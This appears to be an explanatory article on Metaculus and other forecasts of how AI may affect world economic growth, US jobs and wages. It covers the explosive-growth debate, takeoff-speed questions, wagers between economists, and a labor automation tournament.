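# Metaculus forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth, jobs and AI company revenue

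## What is the debate about AI and growth, and how does Metaculus put it to forecasters?

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. Since 2018, its users have forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the world economy, including whether growth will become many times faster, how many jobs AI will eliminate and how much AI companies will earn.

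The growth questions come from a long dispute between economists and AI researchers. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Some researchers think that AI able to do most human work would raise that to about 30%, which they call explosive growth. Most published estimates are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates of what AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the lowest, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07. The highest, about 30, comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the low and high forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. The two highest estimates on Cunningham's list assume that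 AI will eventually be able to do all human work.

### How Metaculus collects and combines forecasts

Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus. Forecasters don't stake money, unlike traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, who buy shares in an outcome. Forecasters compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and for tournament prizes, and many do it for fun, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, a 2026 account of the method.

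Scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by entering the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has an 80% chance. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, entering 80% gains 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected gain of 28. Entering 99% gains 99 points or loses 564, for an expected loss of 34. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, which rewards early forecasts and prompt updates. Forecasters receive their scores only once the outcome is known, so the incentive is weak on a question about 2050 and weaker on one about 2100.

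Metaculus's headline figure is the community prediction, a median of individual forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The site orders each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With a hundred forecasters, the newest ten forecasts carry about 43% of the weight. This weighting means the figure can move quickly on news, and using a median keeps a single extreme forecast from shifting it much. Metaculus excludes bots by default and hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

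Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question by entering a probability. On a question about a number or a date, they draw a curve that spreads their probability over the possible answers, and the site shows the median of the combined curve along with its 25th and 75th percentiles (the "middle half" lies between those two). Many of these questions have an open end, so a forecaster who thinks an event will come very late, or never, can put probability beyond the last date in the range. For example, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly resolved as later than March 29, 2022, the last date in its range.

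A conditional question on Metaculus links two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters estimate the probability that the child resolves yes, first assuming that the parent resolves yes and then assuming that it resolves no. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not happen and scores only the other. The difference between the two forecasts does not necessarily measure the parent's effect on the child, because a world in which very capable AI arrives early probably differs from ours in several other ways that also affect growth.

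For every type of question, the written resolution criteria determine the outcome. The background text above them is meant to inform forecasters, and the criteria override it wherever the two conflict.

### What 30% growth means

In her draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined "transformative AI" as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's path as the Industrial Revolution. She tied this idea to a growth rate. Growth of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, rose tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. A tenfold rise from today's 2–3% would be 20–30% a year.

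A Metaculus user called nostramus quoted this definition in the background to question 7018, along with its corollary that if transformative AI arrives in year Y, the world economy more than doubles by year Y + 4. Cotra's definition covers software that would cause the acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. AI could therefore meet her definition even if slow adoption or a legal ban kept measured growth at 3%.

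The doubling time at a growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Cotra's four-year doubling corresponds to growth of about 19% a year, near the bottom of her range. Even at its fastest, China never sustained more than about 10%.

### Davidson's argument

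Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. In a long 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, her colleague Tom Davidson examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss an estimate like that. He found evidence on both sides. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by a steady 2% a year for 150 years. But over the last ten thousand years, growth has sped up enormously. The world economy once took something like 3,000 years to double.

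1. Many people can use the same idea at once. Double every factory and every worker, and output doubles. Double the stock of ideas too, and output more than doubles.
2. For most of history, extra output fed extra people, and extra people had more ideas. The loop made growth accelerate.
3. Around 1880 the loop broke. Families in rich countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output made people richer without making more of them. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterward.
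4. AI that can replace workers would close the loop again. Output buys AI workers, AI workers produce ideas, ideas raise output, and the additional output buys more AI workers.

Little evidence supports the second step. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The match is striking, but five regions is a small sample. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution instead of a smooth acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to settle which is right.

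Davidson has another argument for the same conclusion that does not rely on ancient history. In ordinary growth models, machines run into diminishing returns because people have to operate them. In a plain-language summary for Open Philanthropy, he imagines giving out the best laptops a billion at a time. The first billion help a lot, but after ten billion, another billion hardly matter because nobody is left to use them. If machines can also do the users' work, that limit goes away.

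A toy calculation shows how much this changes. If machines do all the work, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is the yearly output per dollar of machines. People save a share s of output and spend it on new machines, while a share d of the old ones wears out each year. The stock and output then both grow at the rate sA − d. With s = 0.25, A = 0.33 and d = 0.05, round numbers chosen only for illustration, growth is 0.0825 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. If A is four times larger, growth is 0.33 − 0.05, or 28%. Growth rises almost ninefold because machines still wear out at the same rate. This calculation assumes no new ideas. If research by AI also raised A every year, growth would keep rising.

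The assumption that machines do all the work is demanding. Davidson thinks explosive growth would require AI that can replace people in most jobs, including doing frontier research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at no less than 10%, with an unstable central estimate of about 25%. He thought stagnation was more likely, at about 40%, meaning an economy that by 2100 doubles only about every fifty years.

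### Epoch AI's review and its model

With financial support from Open Philanthropy, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, weighed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Their first argument for it expresses Davidson's loop in equations. Output is Y = AK^β, where A is now the level of technology and β measures how much extra machines, K, raise output. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find, and the ratio λ/φ measures how well research keeps raising A despite this. Growth accelerates whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. The best estimate of the ratio for the US economy is about 0.32, so β has to exceed only 0.68. β would be 1 if doubling the machines doubled output, so on these numbers growth can accelerate even when returns to extra machines diminish considerably.

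Their second argument depends on what an AI worker costs and doesn't require new ideas. Growth passes 30% a year if that cost is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the share of output saved. They assumed that matching a brain takes 10^15 operations a second, which meant about $15,000 per worker at 2023 chip prices, and a savings rate of 20% was then enough. If it takes 10^16 operations, which is within the range of expert guesses, people would have to save everything they produce. Falling chip prices would lower the required savings rate, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against placing much confidence in that estimate.

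In March 2025 Epoch AI released a full simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and research, which together yield "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks, with more digital workers on each. The extra output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of consumption over time.

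In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), growth runs at 2 to 20 times its recent average during the period of automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, but that exceeding 30% requires automating roughly 50–70% of them. They then added frictions: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With these frictions, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated.

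The default settings of Epoch AI's model give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. They also give an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about fifty times the announced commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Nobody at Epoch AI took these results as a forecast. Potlogea and Ho admitted they could not say what the model was missing that put it so far from observed investment. Ege Erdil, a lead author, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Potlogea and Ho drew the more modest conclusion that near-certainty in either direction, meaning a chance below 1% or above 99%, is hard to justify.

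### Bottlenecks, physical limits and regulation

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He first disputed Davidson's argument that growth might rise tenfold because it had done so before, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones answered that the tenfold figure depends on a guess about ancient growth, whereas the rise of about three percentage points is well established, and that nothing in history resembles the 27-point rise needed to reach 30%. Davidson granted that the ratio was uncertain, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3%.

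Jones's main objection is that the tasks AI cannot do would limit growth. When one part of the economy becomes very productive, its prices fall and spending moves to the parts that have not improved, which economists call the Baumol effect. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, but growth in the economy as a whole has not visibly accelerated. Jones estimates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%.

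Davidson's figure for the same case was a fourfold rise. It differs from Jones's because of one parameter, ρ. If a share f of tasks stays with humans and the rest become free, output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ), where ρ is negative, and more so when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With f = 0.5, Davidson's ρ of −0.5 gives 4, while a ρ of about −1.7 gives Jones's 50% rise. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from −1.2 to −0.14, a range that includes Davidson's value but not −1.7. However, those estimates measure how well capital replaces labor in today's economy and may not apply to AI.

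Annual growth depends as much on how quickly output rises as on how far. A fourfold rise means growth of 15% a year if it takes a decade and 32% a year if it takes five years, after which the extra growth ends. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument relies on a jump of this kind. They assume displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, which makes the gain larger. With a tenth of tasks left to humans and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. But they concede that nobody has good information about what f will be, and that the jump could take long enough to keep growth ordinary.

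Growth economists still lean toward Benjamin Jones's side. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these "weak links", which delays the large gains. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

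Physical limits could also slow growth. As Benjamin Jones pointed out, more self-driving cars do not get anyone across town faster, and an AI scientist that needs a bigger particle collider has to wait while people build one. Economists who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly noted that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Davidson counts slow experiments and scarce raw materials among the strongest objections to his view, but he replies that output could grow a lot before reaching such limits. If everyone lived like a person who spends $1 million a year, world output per head would be a hundred times larger. Reaching that level would take almost 18 years of 30% growth and require no new kinds of goods. Jones was not persuaded. He argued that poor countries stay poor largely because of corruption,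 conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would fix those. Erdil and Besiroglu complain, with some justification, that people who cite physical limits seldom work out how much growth the limits would allow.

Epoch AI's own head of economics, Phil Trammell, took up part of this objection in July 2026. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers can double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps must wait for the results of others. The outcome depends on how fast people and machines get better at dividing up research. If that ability keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, a technological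 explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it lags somewhat, the explosion comes more slowly, and if it lags badly, growth rises to a higher rate and stays there. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence cannot show when. Epoch AI's overview of its work, *Economic impact of AI*, takes a similar view, describing the case for transformative effects as strong and their nature and timing as uncertain.

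Regulation could also hold growth down. Benjamin Jones expects doctors, lawyers, pilots and public-sector unions to fight technology that makes their skills worthless, as workers already do when change is slower. Davidson agrees that this could cause long delays but doubts that it could stop explosive growth for good. If one region allowed full automation, it would soon outgrow the others, which would have to follow or become insignificant by comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They see AI as more like nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled imperfectly, than like nuclear power. They also cite Britain's bans on exporting industrial machinery. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s, and Parliament had given up on the bans by the 1840s. These arguments assume that countries compete. They would be weaker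 if the few countries that control advanced chips made a lasting agreement to restrict AI, at least until training AI became cheap.

### Is GDP the right thing to forecast?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objects to using economic growth to measure AI's impact. He cares most about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues that this could come years before growth picks up. Growth would lag behind AI's abilities because firms have to design products and build factories first, while skill at persuasion, politics or war might take effect sooner. He notes that European powers had conquered much of the Americas by 1700, before world output clearly departed from its old trend. A critic replied that Britain's population was already growing unusually fast by then, at 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted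 that the leading country's output is a better measure than world output, and that the historical case supported him less than he had thought.

Official statistics may also miss some of the growth from AI. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that US figures understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the country. It said the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. In June 2026 the newsletter Import AI reported on a paper by economists who found the US "AI economy" growing at 2,000% a year and tried to explain why so little of it is visible in GDP. Errors of a point or two could make the start of an acceleration hard to see, but they could hardly hide growth of 30%.

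Metaculus questions about world output resolve on published figures, so a forecaster can expect AI to upend politics, science or war within a few years and predict ordinary growth over the same period without contradiction.

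## Do forecasters expect AI to make the world economy grow explosively?

Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to grow about one percentage point faster than normal in 2030. Their answers about the rest of the century conflict, with some implying a roughly even chance of explosive growth and others a chance below one in four. The growth questions have each drawn only 35 to 222 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question of when the first general AI system will arrive.

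### If advanced AI arrives

A 2020 Metaculus question asks whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In November 2025 the community prediction was 58%, from 174 forecasters. Although the question's title contains an "if", it is a single yes-or-no question, with no companion forecast for a world without human-level AI.

Metaculus question 7018 asks when, relative to the arrival of AGI, world output will first be 25% higher than in any earlier year. The median forecast in July 2026 was 3.35 years after AGI, from 69 forecasters, and it has stayed between 3.3 and 4.2 years since early 2025. Answers can be negative because growth might take off before any AI passes the question's test for AGI. In February 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1.2 years before AGI to 16.4 years after it (66 forecasters), according to a copy kept by Longterm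 Wiki, an online reference work.

Forecasts of economic growth after AGI have fallen since June 2025. On a 2024 Metaculus question about the world's average annual growth five years after AGI, the median that month was 9.4%, with 32 forecasters, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 3.9% to 23.3%. By June 2026 the median had dropped to 6.0%, with 35 forecasters. Sometime between July and October 2026 it was 7.4%, again with 35 forecasters, and the top of the middle half had fallen to 11.6%. A few people could have caused these changes, because Metaculus gives the newest three of 35 forecasts about 27% of the total weight.

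The two medians, 7.4% average growth and a 25% year about three years after AGI, can both be right if the average covers the five years after AGI and the surge lasts about a year. One year of 25% growth and four of 3% average 7.1% a year. But the feedback loop that Davidson and Epoch AI describe would keep growth high once it started, so it would be odd for it to produce such a short surge.

### With no assumption about AI

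Several Metaculus questions, including *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, don't mention AI. Forecasters presumably take it into account anyway.

| Question | Community prediction | Middle half | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth in 2030 | 4.39% | 2.86–6.01% | 36 | June 2026 |
| New US growth record by 2030 | 12% chance | — | 156 | June 2026 |
| First year of world growth above 6% | January 2053 | — | 37 | June 2026 |
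| First year with world output 30% above its previous peak | October 2059 | August 2038 to 2134 | 114 | February 2026 |
| Fastest year of world growth this century | 11.3% | 7.21–28.9% | 52 | August 2026 |

Even the median forecast for the century's fastest year, 11.3% growth, would be extraordinary, since it would double the economy in six and a half years if sustained. The forecast is also heavily skewed toward faster growth. In August 2026, the lower quartile on Metaculus was four points below the median and the upper quartile was almost 18 points above it, which implies about a one-in-four chance of a year with growth near 29% or higher.

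The median forecast for the first year of 30% growth has moved later, from October 2050 in July 2025 to January 2055 in October 2025 and October 2059 in February 2026. These forecasts predate most of 2026's advances in AI, and forecasts of AGI have since moved earlier. Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was February 2033 in June 2026 and November 2030 in a later reading taken between July and October.

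### Transformative AI and the speed of takeoff

Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) shouldn't be quoted as a forecast of explosive growth, even though Cotra tied her definition of transformative AI to a growth rate. In July 2025 the median forecast was June 2037, from 155 forecasters, who gave an 11% chance that transformative AI would come after 2100. By February 2026 the median was May 2040, from 169 forecasters. Longterm Wiki summarizes the event as AI that compresses decades of scientific and technological progress into years, and doesn't mention GDP. That summary isn't Metaculus' resolution criteria, but the forecasts also suggest that people have something other than explosive growth in mind, because in February 2026 the median date for the first year of 30% growth was 19 years later than the one for transformative AI.

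Other questions concern how suddenly growth would speed up. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an AI takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts points out that the criteria for whether a takeoff had happened at all were usually vague. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that anyone could apply to economic statistics. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

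Christiano's definition of a "slow" takeoff includes changes that most people would find shockingly fast. If annual growth goes from 3% to 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and then 100%, the takeoff counts as slow because output multiplies by 2.6 in the four years before the final one. If growth instead goes from 3% to 10% and then straight to 100%, the takeoff doesn't count as slow, because output rises by only about a fifth over the preceding four years.

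Metaculus adopted the test as a question in 2018. In October 2025, the community prediction from 222 forecasters was 57%. A related Metaculus question from 2022 is whether an eight-year doubling will finish before a two-year doubling does. In September 2025, the community prediction on that question was 61%, from 45 forecasters.

WilliamKiely (2020), a Metaculus user, asked more directly about an economic boom: whether output would double in any four-year interval before 2050. In October 2025, 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. Christiano's question is also scheduled to resolve in 2050, so if a "yes" requires a four-year doubling by then, its 57% is too high to be consistent with the 43%. The two forecasts agree if people answered Christiano's question assuming that some kind of boom happens, in which case 57% is the chance that the boom is gradual. A one-year doubling also produces a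 four-year doubling, so 43% would be the chance of any boom by 2050. The chance of a gradual boom would then be about 25% (0.57 × 0.43), and the chance of an abrupt one about 18%.

### Do the answers fit together?

The forecasts conflict, most clearly in two that don't assume anything about AGI. In February 2026, forecasters gave a 50% chance that output would exceed its previous peak by 30% in some year up to October 2059. In August 2026, the forecast for the century's fastest year of growth gave less than a 25% chance of 30% growth in any year before 2101. Output can't exceed its previous peak by 30% unless it grows by at least 30% that year, so at least one of these forecasts is badly wrong.

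Another pair of forecasts conflicts over a shorter period. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that there will be no year of 30% growth before 2043. In November 2025, 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave him an 85% chance of winning, which implies a 15% chance of such a year. Yet a month earlier, Metaculus forecasters on the 30% question had given a 25% chance of one before December 2035, a higher chance over a period seven years shorter. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, the market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* put the chance of a 30% year before 2043 at 45% in July 2025, three times the figure from the Caplan question.

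The forecasts about AGI add to the problem. Taking the median date for AGI in June 2026 (February 2033) and adding 3.35 years puts 25% growth in mid-2036. That sum isn't strictly valid, because the median of a total need not equal the total of the medians. A weaker calculation avoids the difficulty:

1. In June 2026 forecasters gave a 75% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by June 2041.
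2. In February 2026 they gave a 75% chance that 25% growth would come no later than 16.4 years after AGI.
3. Whatever the connection between the two events, the chance of both is at least 75% + 75% − 100%, or 50%.
4. The forecasts therefore imply at least an even chance of a 25% year by late 2057.

The calculation assumes that AGI means the same thing in both questions. Its result fits well with the median of 2059 for the first year of 30% growth. It doesn't fit with the median of 11.3% for growth in the century's fastest year, which implies that a year of 25% growth is less likely than not even by 2100. The 58% forecast for 30% growth after human-level AI also conflicts with the 11.3% figure. Both can hold only if the chance that human-level AI arrives in time to affect this century's growth is below about 43%.

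Differences in timing explain little of this. The two readings about 30% growth before 2043 were taken only a month apart, and the century forecast was 11.3% in both June and August 2026.

Differences in who answered probably explain more. In December 2024 the Metaculus forecast for a four-year doubling before 2050 was 34.4%, from 91 people. Ten months later it was 43%, from 92 people. Caplan's betting record may also influence answers to the question about his bet. When Metaculus announced its series on his bets, it advertised his unbroken winning streak of nearly two decades, which gives forecasters a reason to back him whatever they think of AI.

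Another likely cause is old forecasts, since few new forecasters join to outweigh the people who answered years ago. The question on human-level AI and 30% growth had 174 forecasters and a prediction of 58% in both October and November 2025, and Christiano's question gained one forecaster between April and October of that year.

Weak incentives make these problems worse. Someone who forecasts growth in 2090 gains almost nothing from checking the answer against a related question. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters on question 7018 gave a 4.9% chance to 25% growth arriving more than fifty years before AGI. That would require AGI to be more than fifty years away, and it looks more like a carelessly drawn curve than a considered view. But carelessness alone would not raise one group of answers and lower another.

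The form of the question may explain why the forecasts differ. Forecasters tend to give large probabilities when a question asks whether or when growth will cross a dramatic threshold, and modest numbers when it asks for a growth rate. The Caplan question is an exception, so this is at best a partial explanation. Until the same people answer both kinds of question on the same day, a range of about 25% to 50% summarizes Metaculus's forecasts of explosive growth this century more fairly than any single figure.

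### Other panels of forecasters

The same people can still give inconsistent forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 89 experts debated long-term risks for four months. One question was whether world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in any year by 2100. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median probability of 2.75% for the superforecasters and 19% for the experts. A figure of 16.9% is also quoted for the experts, but only ten of them contributed to it.

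A follow-up survey included two questions about 15% growth, one that named it directly and one that used it as the definition of transformative AI. Superforecasters gave it a 3% chance by 2100 and a 3.8% chance by 2070, while experts gave it 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. The difference in wording alone was enough to produce inconsistent forecasts, since an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100.

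Most of the Metaculus questions imply a probability well above even the experts' 19%, and for growth twice as fast. But the tournament's forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

The newest large panel is also cautious. For its March 2026 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts from government and business. Economists forecast this modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

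The panel also forecast growth under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. Experts expected US growth of only about 4% in this scenario, and economists 3.5%, rates the American economy reached after the Second World War. Cunningham had attributed the disagreement about growth mainly to differing views of AI's future abilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

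Some of the gap between this panel and more dramatic estimates comes from the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. The institute told its forecasters that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. A September working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) instead models AI that is already doing the work. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. In its "modest" one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Metaculus's questions about AGI, like the panel's scenarios, are about capabilities. An AI system can pass a test for AGI long before most firms have adopted it, so a median of three years from AGI to 25% growth is a bold forecast.

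### Wagers on fast growth

In 2023 Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote Metaculus's question on transformative AI, that the world economy would not grow explosively. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if real gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak for any year by January 1, 2043. Caplan would then owe him whatever $2,000 put into the S&P 500 in July 2023 is worth by then. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same day. They tied the stakes to the stock index because $2,000 would be trivial in the world Barnett expects.

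At the bet's odds, Barnett expects to profit if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20%, and Caplan expects to profit if he thinks it is below that. Barnett argues, much as Davidson does, that a workforce of AIs can grow much faster than a human one because people can copy software cheaply. Caplan answers that bottlenecks, especially political ones, will hold back growth, and asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade. Barnett needs only 30% growth to win, so Caplan's example overstates what he is betting against.

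Caplan has a broader bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Output could quadruple over twenty years with steady growth of 7.2% a year, so Karnofsky can win without a single explosive year. He can also win if a catastrophe halves output, which makes the odds even weaker evidence about growth. Caplan judges the outcome himself and has agreed to count production that official statistics miss, such as factories that AIs run in space.

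In the largest of these wagers, dated August 15–16, 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure includes only humans. The stakes again imply a break-even probability of 20%, though neither side gave that as its forecast.

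Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they think the effects on GDP will arrive with long and variable lags. They therefore consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, though even that would be massive. The wager can settle as soon as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes data for a qualifying quarter. If no quarter qualifies, Moll's side wins when the bureau releases its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034.

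## What do forecasters expect AI to do to jobs and wages?

Metaculus forecasters expect the United States to have about 2% fewer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, though many think it could have more. The figure comes from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026), a website that shows the results of a forecasting tournament on AI and work. On December 5, 2026, the middle half of the forecast ranged from an 11.3% fall to a 4.5% rise.

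### The tournament and its forecasts

On April 7, christian (2026) announced the *Labor Automation Tournament* on behalf of the organizers, with 93 questions and $35,000 in prizes. According to Metaculus, the Hub followed on April 20, in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The largest prize pool, $20,000, rewards accuracy on questions that resolve after 2031 and will not be paid until 2036. Another $10,000 is for questions that resolve sooner, and $5,000 goes to people who wrote well-reasoned comments, whether or not their forecasts come true.

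Ordinary Metaculus users forecast on the project alongside five "Pro Forecasters" whom Metaculus employs. The Pro Forecasters have top scores on at least 75 resolved questions and must explain their answers. Metaculus resolves questions about particular occupations using a yearly survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). If the bureau changes its job categories, Metaculus will convert the new figures to the 2025 categories.

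The table shows how the forecasts for 2035 have moved. Changes in employment, productivity and wages are relative to 2025.

| Forecast for 2035 | Launch (April) | June 5 | December 5 | Middle half (December) | Forecasters (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment | −3% | −2.0% | −2.2% | −11.3 to +4.5% | 61 |
| Software developers | — | −8.1% | −10.4% | −31.8 to +4.9% | 61 |
| Registered nurses | — | +10.6% | +11.8% | +1.4 to +28.7% | 56 |
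| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 11.6% | 10.5% | 7.9–13.6% | 54 |
| Average working week (hours) | 34 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 31.6–38.8 | 47 |
| Labor productivity | — | +25.1% | +27.5% | +17.5 to +40.2% | 42 |
| Labor share of national income | — | 57.1% | 55.7% | 51.0–60.3% | 50 |
| Median hourly wage | — | +5.2% | +3.0% | −4.1 to +11.3% | 38 |

Some forecasts differ from published ratings of how much each occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Teachers rate high, but forecasters expect only 3.3% fewer teachers by 2035 because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse laborers and movers rate low because their work is physical, yet forecasters expect 6.5% fewer. The Pro Forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree about how soon robots will affect these jobs. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost certainly be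 selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Yann Riviere points out that eliminating seven million jobs would require building a great many robots.

### Have the forecasts become milder?

At launch, Metaculus reported a forecast that the most vulnerable occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035. That figure was the average of the three lowest median forecasts, which were for software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services. The average forecast decline for the same three occupations had shrunk to 6.3% by June 5, but had grown to 9.6% by December 5.

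Most of the softening therefore happened in the first seven weeks, too early for the summer's employment data to have caused it. A more likely explanation is that the group of forecasters was small and changing. In June only 28 people had forecast the number of financial specialists, and the middle half of their forecast ranged from a 25.7% fall to a 19.4% rise. When opinions differ that much, a few new forecasts can move the median a lot. Selecting the three worst forecasts also exaggerates the damage, because some of them will be low by chance.

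Since June, forecasters have become more pessimistic about nine of the fifteen occupations in the tournament. As more people joined, forecasts of strong growth in office jobs largely disappeared. The upper quartile fell from +25.3% to +4.9% for software developers and from +19.4% to +3.6% for financial specialists. Wage forecasts also fell. Only the forecasts for new graduates' unemployment and the length of the working week have steadily become less severe. The change in the total employment forecast since launch is too small to mean much.

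### How much of the change is due to AI?

The main questions don't mention AI, so Metaculus has to argue that the answers reflect expectations about AI. It cites the Pro Forecasters' explanations, compares the forecasts with official projections, and asks conditional questions. In response to one of these in December, 48 forecasters expected employment to be 0.7% higher in 2035 if AI stops improving on benchmarks, the standard tests of its abilities. That is about three percentage points above the main forecast.

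Stagnation in AI progress raises the lower quartile of the forecast by six percentage points, from −11.3% to −5.2%, but the upper quartile by only one and a half. Forecasters seem to see further AI progress mainly as a risk of heavy job losses, and less as a cause of a steady reduction in employment.

The three-point gap is still a poor measure of AI's effect, partly because different people answered the two questions. Metaculus plans a later comparison that uses only the Pro Forecasters. A halt in benchmark scores also wouldn't stop AI from spreading, and the gap leaves out any jobs lost as it spreads. Under the stagnation version of Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, forecasters noted that existing models would become cheaper to run and that people would learn to get more out of them.

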